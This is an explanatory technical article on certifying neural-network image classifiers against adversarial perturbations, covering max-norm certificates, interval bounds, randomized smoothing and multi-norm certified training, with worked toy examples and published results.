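# Local robustness verification and attacks outside the verified neighbourhood

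## What a max-norm certificate proves, and the objection raised in 2018

Local robustness verification is a branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a trained neural network gives the same classification to every input within a stated distance of one chosen input. Most of the field grew up in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, and most of it measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel. A successful proof rules out every attack inside the neighbourhood, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover altered images outside the neighbourhood, even those that anybody would put in the same class as the original, or the neighbourhoods of images that nobody checked.

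### Adversarial examples, norms and balls

In this section, x is an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y is its true label, the class that people assign to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example as x' = x + δ, where the change δ satisfies ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the classifier's output at x' differs from y. The double bars denote a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The number ε is the radius, the size of the largest change the attacker may make. The inputs within ε of x form a ball around x. The norm determines the ball's shape and the radius determines its size, so a robustness claim that omits either is incomplete.

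The max norm, written ℓ∞, is the size of the largest change to any one coordinate. Its ball of radius ε is a box in which every coordinate can move up or down by up to ε at the same time, independently of the others. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, ε = 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to eight levels. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so within a fixed radius, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A third measure, ℓ0, counts the changed coordinates, regardless of how far each one moved.

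Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, an attacker with a max-norm limit of ε can move every input by ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If every weight has size 0.01, changing each value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses this sum to explain why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. When a model relies on many weak features, an attacker can push all of them in the wrong direction at once.

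In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) call the max norm a commonly used proxy for "imperceptible", a word that is hard to define formally. Nobody chose the norm because it matches human eyesight. The paper justifies working on the proxy on the grounds that, even there, nobody yet knew how to build an image classifier that was both accurate and robust.

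### Local robustness as a formula

A classifier is locally robust at x, with radius ε in the max norm, if the following holds:

for every x' with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the class of x' equals the class of x.

"Class" here means the class the model predicts. A certificate is a proof of this statement for one x and one ε. More generally, a certificate can cover any perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs the defender specifies. The most common example is a ball.

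Definitions of local robustness differ slightly in which label they require the network to give throughout the neighbourhood of x. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the label that the network gave to x, while *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) requires the correct label. The definitions disagree only when the network misclassifies x. In that case, the first still allows a valid certificate, because the proof establishes only that the label stays constant. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, avoids this problem because it is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε.

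### Testing and verification bound the failure rate from opposite sides

The obvious way to check a model's robustness is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Any misclassified input PGD finds is a failure of the model, but if PGD finds none, the model may be robust or the attack may have been too weak.

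Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, two of the creators of the attack library CleverHans, distinguished testing from verification in a June 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They wrote that a tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n exist, but anyone responsible for security wants to know that at most n exist. Testing gives a lower bound on the failure rate, and only verification gives an upper bound.

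An attack can miss an adversarial example that an exhaustive search finds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested a small network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten eight. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

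Raghunathan and colleagues produced one of the first certificates that a network could be trained to satisfy. Their network had one hidden layer of 500 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an error of 4.2% on unaltered test images. At ε = 0.1, PGD raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack within that limit could raise it above 35%. PGD therefore gives the lower bound on the worst-case error, and the certificate gives the upper bound.

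Within a max-norm ball of radius ε, the margin of a wrong class over the right one can grow by at most ε times the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the ball. Computing that largest sum is intractable, so Raghunathan and colleagues replaced it with a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve and whose answer is never too low. They then trained the network to keep this upper bound small. This training was essential. A network of the same shape trained on PGD-attacked images had only about 11% error under PGD, but its certificate was far too loose to confirm that robustness. They also tested a network that other researchers had trained with a rival bound based on linear programming. The rival bound guaranteed an error of at most 26% on that network, while the semidefinite bound guaranteed only 93%. A missing certificate can therefore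 be due to a weak proof technique rather than a weak network.

Verifiers are either complete or incomplete. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer, but it never certifies a false statement. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the verification problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), so the known complete methods need exponential time in the worst case.

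### Interval bound propagation on a network small enough to check by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest incomplete method. Layer by layer, it computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value that hold for every input in the ball. For layers that take weighted sums, Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by its midpoint and half-width. The midpoints pass through the layer as an ordinary input would, and the half-widths do the same with every weight replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU unit's output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints gives the new interval.

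Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1 − x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

score = 2·h1 + h2 − 0.55

A score above zero means the positive class. Take the input x = (0.6, 0.4) and the radius ε = 0.05.

| Quantity | Value at x | Interval over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.60 | [0.55, 0.65] |
| x2 | 0.40 | [0.35, 0.45] |
| h1 | 0.20 | [0.10, 0.30] |
| h2 | 0.50 | [0.40, 0.60] |
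| score | 0.35 | [0.05, 0.65] |

The lower limit of the score is 2 × 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.55 = 0.05. Because this is positive, all of the infinitely many points in the ball get the positive class. This calculation is a complete certificate and requires only a few additions.

The interval is wider than it needs to be. An attacker must raise x2 to 0.45 to push h1 down to 0.10, but lower it to 0.35 to push h2 down to 0.40, so no single input does both. The interval method does not account for this because it does not track the inputs the two units share. Both units stay active throughout this ball, so the score there equals 3·x1 − x2 − 1.05, and its exact range is [0.15, 0.55]. Methods such as CROWN, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, carry a linear function of the original inputs through the layers and would recover this exact range. Interval bounds certify the example only up to a radius of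 about 0.058, although the network is robust up to 0.0875. In deep networks, the excess width compounds from layer to layer.

Swapping the two values gives the input (0.4, 0.6). If the inputs are neighbouring pixels, the swap mirrors the picture, and a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat. The first hidden unit drops to zero, the second stays at 0.5, and the score is −0.05, so the network outputs the other class. The certificate is still correct, because the swap moved each coordinate by 0.2, four times the certified radius. No sound verifier could certify this network at radius 0.2, because the max-norm ball of that radius around the original input contains the swapped input, which has a negative score.

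Interval bounds are usually useless on real networks unless the networks were trained with them. Gowal and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss, which sets the true class's score to its lower bound and every other class's score to its upper bound. They raised ε slowly from zero because training was otherwise unstable. This training made the crude bound tight. Verified error is the share of test images for which there is no proof that the predicted class is correct and stays constant. It was 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 67.96% at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes, it was 93.87% at ε = 1/255, the first result on that dataset better than guessing.

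Randomised smoothing is a different approach that scales to much larger networks. It builds a new classifier from any existing one by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifying each copy, and returning the class with the most votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, pB is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The formula is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. The method estimates these probabilities by sampling, because they cannot be computed exactly for a neural network, so the certificate holds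 with a stated high probability instead of with certainty. It applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network. On full-size ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and 12% at radius 3.0.

### The objection

Goodfellow and Papernot argued clearly for verification, but they were also among the first to spell out how little it covered. They closed their 2017 survey of existing verifiers with two limits. First, each verifier proved only that the class stays constant in some neighbourhood of a specific point x, and nobody can list all the points around which a classifier ought to be stable, because nobody can imagine every natural input it will receive. Second, the neighbourhoods were somewhat arbitrary. Researchers used small balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs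 to one class. The region people would assign to that class is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that nobody knows how to write down.

A year later, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) recast the second limit as a security problem in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. A defender who chooses a neighbourhood is predicting what attackers will do, and cannot foresee every attack. The defender may prove that a max-norm ball of radius ε contains no adversarial examples, and an attacker may then find a new way to change x that should preserve its class but has a large max norm. The mirrored input above is a small example. Goodfellow et al. considered the other limit an even greater challenge: guaranteeing anything near new test points that the defender has never seen. A verifier needs a specific x and a label to compare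 against, and neither is available for a future input.

The two texts disagree about who built the first verifier of this kind. The 2017 post credits Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. Their system handled networks with one hidden layer, and they demonstrated it on fewer than a dozen hidden units. The 2018 article credits Huang and colleagues, whose method the post describes as an improvement on the earlier one. Their paper dates from 2016, so the dates favour the post. Both texts note that the later system scaled to ImageNet classifiers by relying on assumptions, including that only some hidden units matter for a given input. It could miss an adversarial example that breaks this assumption.

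Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot still called for more verification tools, as the way out of an arms race in which the next attack defeated each new defence. They left open whether the defender could win at all. The classical "no free lunch" theorem states that all supervised classifiers do equally well on new points when averaged over every possible dataset. It was an open question whether a similar result holds when an attacker can make small changes to the test points.

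### The reply: a small ball is necessary, and a claim must be testable

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to evaluating defences, gives the standard reply. Goodfellow and Papernot are among its nine authors, so it is more the same people working out what to do next than a rebuttal. The guide concedes that robustness in a norm ball does not imply robustness against more realistic attackers. But it argues that a model that fails when every pixel changes by an invisible amount will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Robustness in a small norm ball is therefore necessary for real robustness, and in 2019 hardly any model had convincingly achieved it.

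The other half of the reply is about what makes a claim scientific. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture. A norm and a radius make the claim precise enough to test. Attacks meant to refute the claim must also stay within its threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example found under a different limit, such as a max norm below 0.1, does not refute that claim. They still regard such a finding as important, because it shows that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

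*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar but more hopeful argument. It concedes that norms are an inadequate measure of how similar two images look, and that small geometric changes also fool classifiers, but it uses the max norm as a simple setting whose lessons may later apply to realistic ones.

The reply's claim of necessity strictly holds only if the realistic attacker can make every change the ball allows. That is plainly true of someone who edits image files, but less clear for someone who can put an object in front of a camera but cannot adjust individual pixels by one part in 255. For malware, Carlini and colleagues observe that the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its harm. Their "almost certainly" is a judgement about typical cases, and it is sensible for images.

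The point about testability is stronger, although it answers a different worry. It explains why a defender should write down a perturbation set, but not how to choose one that attackers will stay within. In the toy network, adding a third hidden unit, h3 = relu(x2 − x1), with the same weight as h1, makes the mirrored input score 0.35, just as the original does. The old certificate still holds, because h3 is zero throughout the old ball, and the same calculation certifies a second ball around the mirror image. This repair is easy once somebody has thought of mirroring, but the objection was about changes that nobody has thought of, and a verifier cannot identify those.

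In their guide, Carlini and colleagues agree with the objection about unseen inputs. They note that a proof generally covers a specific set of examples, while the property people care about concerns all the others. For that reason, they do not treat these proofs as equivalent to proofs about cryptographic algorithms.

### What verifiers check in 2026

The usual specification has hardly changed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call local robustness the most widely studied property in the field. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most work takes it as the specification. The paper then turns to global robustness, which compares the network's outputs across pairs of inputs with no fixed reference point. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines its whole task in terms of the correct class staying constant within a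 max-norm ball. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) also uses the max norm, citing its use in other verification research as a reason.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the field's annual competition. One set of problems came from six image classifiers that were state of the art for certified robustness. The figures below show this in practice for three of them, with the competition's winning verifier allowed 1,000 seconds per image.

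| Test images and max-norm radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96%, or a certified accuracy of about 32%, on the same dataset and at the same radius as the middle row. Eight years of work have added roughly three and a half percentage points. Verifying robustness within the small ball is still hard, which lends some support to those who wanted to solve that problem first.

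Some of the competition's problems depart from the usual specification, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' reasons. The cersyve problems concern safety properties that hold across the entire bounded state space of a control system. The MetaRoom problems concern a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, but the verifier still receives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, which is again a box. The set closest to what the 2018 article called for covers real-world distribution shifts, which its proposers describe as less studied than norm-bounded robustness. It places a generative model in front of a digit classifier and requires a proof over every sheared version of a digit that the generative model can produce from a small ball of internal settings. Such a proof can cover images far from the original in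 max norm, but it covers real shearing only as well as the generative model imitates it.

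## Networks certified in one norm and attacked in another

An attacker can leave a max-norm ball without rotating or redrawing the picture, by changing a few pixels by a lot instead of every pixel by a little. Such a change is often small in some other norm. Of all the attacks outside the ball, these are the closest to what verifiers already handle. Researchers have used them on networks with max-norm certificates and have tried to extend the certificates to cover them.

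### The same change in four norms

Researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, as well as the max norm, ℓ2 and ℓ0. The table compares two changes to a 28 × 28 greyscale image (784 pixels).

| Norm | Every pixel moves by 0.1 | One pixel moves by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | 78.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ0 | 784 | 1 |

The one-pixel change is much smaller than the other change in every norm except the max norm, where it is four times larger. A max-norm certificate of radius 0.1 covers everything in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand column.

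A max-norm certificate of radius 0.1 also covers the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls of radius 0.1, which are very small. This is because no coordinate can change by more than the perturbation's ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm. The harder case is when neither ball contains the other. In d dimensions, this happens for a max-norm ball of radius ε∞ and an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ when ε∞ < ε₁ < d·ε∞.

### A linear score with one heavy weight

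A linear classifier shows why robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, and exceeds the decision threshold by a margin m. Changing the pixels by δ shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ.

An attacker with a max-norm limit of ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of ε does best by spending the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖∞. The smallest changes that reach the decision boundary are therefore:

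max norm: m / ‖w‖₁

ℓ1: m / ‖w‖∞

For ℓ2 the formula is m / ‖w‖₂. Max-norm robustness requires the sum of the weights' absolute values to be small, while ℓ1 robustness requires that no single weight is large in absolute value.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, one with weight 0.5 and the other 783 with weight 0.001, and m = 0.2. The weights add up to 1.283, so the max-norm radius is 0.2 / 1.283 ≈ 0.156. A certificate at ε = 0.1 is valid because the worst attack in that ball lowers the score by only 0.128, which is less than m. But the ℓ1 radius is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Changing only the pixel with weight 0.5 by 0.4 reaches the boundary, and any further change crosses it.

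Spreading the same total weight evenly gives each pixel a weight of about 0.0016. The max-norm radius is still 0.156, but the ℓ1 radius rises to about 122. An attacker would have to change the values of at least 123 pixels across their whole range to change the class. The two classifiers have identical max-norm certificates, but their ℓ1 radii differ by a factor of about 300.

### What happened to certified networks

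In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested whether certified networks have this weakness in practice. They compared eleven training methods on four datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units.

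For each image, the attacker could choose any change in the union of an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and a max-norm ball. The radii, in that order, were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the two greyscale datasets; 3, 0.2 and 4/255 for the traffic signs; and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ1 radius of 3 is just enough to turn one black pixel of a colour photograph white.

Robust error is the share of images that a network gets wrong under the worst allowed change. Attacks again give the lower bound, and the upper bound is the share of images for which at least one of the three balls has no certificate. Croce and Hein computed both bounds on the first 1,000 test images.

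Three of the methods trained networks for max-norm certificates, giving twelve networks across the four datasets. The upper bound on robust error over the union was 100% for eleven of them and 99.6% for the other. Networks trained for ℓ2 certificates did little better; their lowest bound was 80.9%, on the traffic signs.

The table compares one max-norm method, by Wong and Kolter, with Croce and Hein's remedy, which trains for the max norm and ℓ1 together. All figures are error rates in per cent.

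| Dataset | Trained for | Unaltered images | Max norm only, upper bound | Union, lower bound | Union, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | max norm | 1.21 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 100 |
| MNIST | max norm and ℓ1 | 3.04 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | max norm | 21.73 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | max norm and ℓ1 | 18.57 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| Traffic signs | max norm | 15.57 | 36.6 | 87.8 | 100 |
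| Traffic signs | max norm and ℓ1 | 15.98 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | max norm | 38.91 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | max norm and ℓ1 | 46.96 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

An upper bound of 100% means that the verifier could not certify any image for all three balls, not that attacks succeed on every image. On MNIST, the attacks raised the max-norm network's error to only 4.8%. They failed on the other 95.2% of images, but the verifier could not certify those images either.

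On the traffic signs, the network trained with the same method had an error of 87.8% under attack, and ℓ1 attacks alone produced that figure. The same ℓ1 attacks raised the error of an ordinary, undefended network to only 60.5%. The certified network's error on unaltered signs was also about nine percentage points higher, but that explains only a third of the difference. Training for one norm seems to have made this network easier to attack in another.

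The verification tools account for part of the 100%. For the max norm, Croce and Hein could also use an exact solver, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The solver's shortcuts work well only in that norm, so they had to use a looser method for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The effect is visible on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where every ℓ2 attack they ran on the undefended networks produced a change that also lay inside the max-norm ball, yet the upper bound on ℓ2 error for the max-norm networks was above 99%.

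### The gap between two certified balls

Croce and Hein's remedy starts from a geometric question. Suppose a network has certificates for both the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and the max-norm ball of radius 0.1 around a 784-pixel image. The two certificates together guarantee some ℓ2 radius, which is the distance to the nearest point outside both balls:

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1)) = √(0.01 + 0.81/783) ≈ 0.105

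To reach that point, an attacker changes one pixel by 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.9 of the ℓ1 budget over the other 783 pixels. The resulting guarantee is hardly better than the 0.1 that the max-norm certificate provides on its own.

The convex hull of the two balls is much larger than their union. It contains every point on a line segment between a point in one ball and a point in the other. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, as it is here, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has radius √(ε₁ε∞) = √0.1 ≈ 0.316, three times the previous figure. This radius does not depend on the number of pixels, whereas the radius for the union shrinks towards 0.1 as the image grows.

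The larger radius is valid only if the classifier is linear throughout the relevant region. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every line segment between them does too, and the whole hull has a single class. A curved or bent boundary can avoid both balls and still pass through the rest of the hull.

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, within which no unit switches on or off. Croce and Hein therefore need the ℓ1 and max-norm balls around an image to lie within the linear piece that contains it. Their training method, MMR-Universal, adds a penalty whenever the edge of that piece, or a decision boundary, comes too close to a training image in either norm.

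MMR-Universal was the only one of the eleven methods to give a useful upper bound on error for all four datasets. On the traffic signs, it guaranteed an error of at most 52.4%, while attacks raised the error of nine of the other ten networks above that level. The exception was a network trained on attacks in all three norms, which had an error of at least 45.2% and no certificates.

The method reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Compared with undefended networks, error rose from 0.85% to 3.04% on MNIST, from 9.32% to 18.57% on Fashion-MNIST, from 6.77% to 15.98% on the traffic signs, and from 23.29% to 46.96% on CIFAR-10. Much of this increase is usual for certified training, since the max-norm networks also lost accuracy. But the original guarantee also became weaker. On MNIST, the certified max-norm error rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, and attacks over the union succeeded more often on the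 new network than on the old one, so the new network may be less robust even though it comes with a proof.

### Why the volume of the balls is a poor guide

Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, offer a simple explanation for why a defence built for one norm can fail against attacks in another. They prove that if a max-norm ball and an ℓ2 ball have equal volume, the fraction of that volume they share shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. In high dimensions, a defence that covers only one ball would therefore cover almost none of the other.

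A random point in a max-norm ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has coordinates between −1 and 1, each with an average square of 1/3, so its squared length is about d/3. The ℓ2 ball of equal volume has a squared radius of only about 0.234d. Almost every point of the max-norm ball therefore lies outside the ℓ2 ball when d is large, even though the two balls overlap heavily in two dimensions.

Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the argument would be conclusive only if adversarial examples were spread evenly through the ball. Their own experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that the examples are not. A network trained on max-norm attacks kept 43% accuracy against max-norm attacks and 37% against ℓ2 attacks from a ball of equal volume, while an undefended network kept 0% against either. Most of the protection carried over to ℓ2 attacks, even though the two balls have almost no volume in common.

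In 784 dimensions, a random point in the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 lies outside the max-norm ball of radius 0.1 with a probability of only about 10⁻³³, so the max-norm ball covers essentially all of the ℓ1 ball's volume. Yet none of the adversarial examples that Croce and Hein's ℓ1 attacks found on undefended networks lay inside the max-norm ball. The attacks found points in the corners of the ℓ1 ball, where the whole perturbation budget goes to a few pixels. These corners have almost no volume, but concentrating the perturbation on heavily weighted pixels affects the network's output the most.

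### A task on which no classifier resists both attacks

The traffic-sign result raises the question of whether better training could give robustness in both norms or whether the two are in conflict. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable for one artificial task. The task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally likely, and each input has two kinds of features:

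- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with some probability p₀ of at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Each weak feature alone is almost pure noise, but a classifier that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time when d = 784 and α = 3, which makes η about 0.107.

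In the theorem, the attacker can make either a max-norm change of up to 2η or an ℓ1 change of up to 2. Every classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, so no classifier does better on this average than one that always answers +1.

The proof needs only one attack in each norm. The max-norm attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the other class, so that their mean becomes −yη, and leaves x₀ unchanged. The ℓ1 attacker uses the whole budget to flip the sign of x₀.

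After the max-norm attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks always add up to 1.

This is a stronger version of the linear example. A classifier that relies on x₀ has one heavy weight, so it resists max-norm perturbations but not ℓ1 perturbations. A classifier that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to max-norm perturbations instead. In the linear example, the defender could avoid this problem by choosing different weights, but here every choice is vulnerable in at least one of the two norms.

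The theorem depends on the two attacks being large enough to erase, between them, everything that distinguishes the classes. A person shown the attacked inputs would also have to guess. At the radii researchers use for ordinary photographs, people still recognise the object after either attack, so some way of classifying such pictures robustly must exist. Tramèr and Boneh claim only that current networks may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the artificial task.

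Their experiments indicate a real but smaller conflict. The experiments used adversarial training, so the networks had no certificates. On CIFAR-10, with a max-norm radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, a network trained only on max-norm attacks had 71.0% accuracy against max-norm attacks and 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks. A network trained only on ℓ1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy against ℓ1 attacks. A single network trained on the more damaging of the two attacks for each image had 61.1% accuracy against an attacker who could use either. Without a conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points.

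Results on MNIST were much worse. Three separate networks had accuracies of 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% under max-norm, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks respectively, but the best combined network had only 52.4% against all three. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to how networks learn to resist max-norm attacks on digits. Most background pixels are exactly 0, and the first layer learns to filter out any value below 0.3, the training radius. An attacker can bypass this filter by changing one pixel by more than 0.3. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD cannot find such changes, because small changes below the threshold have almost no effect on the output.

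The max-norm network therefore looked robust to ℓ2 changes under PGD, where it kept 78.1% accuracy, but it kept only 14.0% against an attack that uses no gradients. This is a reason to be cautious about the gap between 4.8% and 100% in Croce and Hein's MNIST results, although they used several kinds of attack.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for instance by using half of the max-norm budget and half of the ℓ1 budget. Every such mixture lies in the convex hull of the two balls. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing does not help the attacker against a linear classifier, for the same reason that the hull guarantee holds. On CIFAR-10, mixing max-norm and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that the network was close to linear around the test images. Mixing max-norm changes with small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%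 for a network trained on both.

### Certified training for several norms

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh suggested certified training as a possible way to avoid misleading gradients, but expected certificates for several kinds of change to be even weaker than certificates for one. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) tried certified training with a family of methods called CURE in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They describe CURE as the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, although Croce and Hein had already certified smaller networks deterministically in three norms.

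CURE builds on a training method that finds an adversarial example in the ball and applies interval bound propagation to a small box around it. This is less strict than bounding the whole ball but trains more accurate networks, and a separate verifier provides the certificates afterwards. The simplest versions compute the resulting loss for both the max norm and ℓ2, then add the two losses or take the larger. A more elaborate version also trains the network to have similar safety margins in the two norms on images it can already certify. Another version briefly retrains a finished max-norm network.

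The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with radii of 8/255 in max norm, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1.0 in ℓ1. The last four columns are certified accuracies. CURE's training did not include ℓ1.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Max norm | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
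| CURE by retraining | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the max-norm network is certified for all three balls on 3.5% of images, and CURE raises this to 29.3%. The 25.8% in the paper's abstract is the gain in percentage points, not the accuracy reached. The best result rose from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet.

How much accuracy CURE from scratch loses depends on the network it is compared with. Compared with the max-norm network, it loses about two points of ordinary accuracy and two points of certified max-norm accuracy, but gains a great deal elsewhere. Compared with the ℓ2 network, it loses 29 points of ordinary accuracy and half of the certified ℓ2 accuracy. As with Croce and Hein's 100%, a missing certificate here does not mean that an attack succeeded.

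Training for several norms has not become standard practice. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers only the max norm and calls this standard for certified training.

### Proving robustness to a few changed pixels

Verifying robustness in the ℓ0 norm requires a different kind of verifier. The attacker may change up to t pixels, anywhere in the image and by any amount. A 784-pixel image has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels. An attacker limited to a contiguous patch has far fewer choices.

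A max-norm verifier can't certify robustness to ℓ0 attacks by using a larger box. The attacker could pick any pixel and give it any value, so the smallest box that contains the ℓ0 ball contains every possible image. The verifier could certify that box only if the classifier gave every image the same class, which no useful classifier does.

For a linear score, the exact answer is still easy to compute. The verifier calculates the most that each pixel could lower the score within its allowed range, then adds up the t largest amounts. The evenly weighted classifier from the linear example passes this test for any 122 pixels. The classifier with one heavy weight fails at a single pixel if that pixel can change by more than 0.4.

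Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, extended this calculation to colour images and used it to propagate bounds through deep networks. They proved that the convex hull of an ℓ0 ball is the intersection of the box of all possible images and a shape like a stretched ℓ1 ball. Volume is again misleading here, because in high dimensions the second shape has almost the same volume as the hull, but a verifier that uses it alone must count the worst pixel t times. In their tests with more than four pixels, this was worse than using the box alone.

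Even the exact calculation over the hull is usually too loose for a whole deep network. On CIFAR-10, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested a network that classified 70 of 100 images correctly. A slower, exact verifier proved that 61 of these were robust to any change of one pixel, but the fast bound certified none. Nearly all of the fast bound's failures were therefore due to the proof method rather than to actual vulnerability to one-pixel changes.

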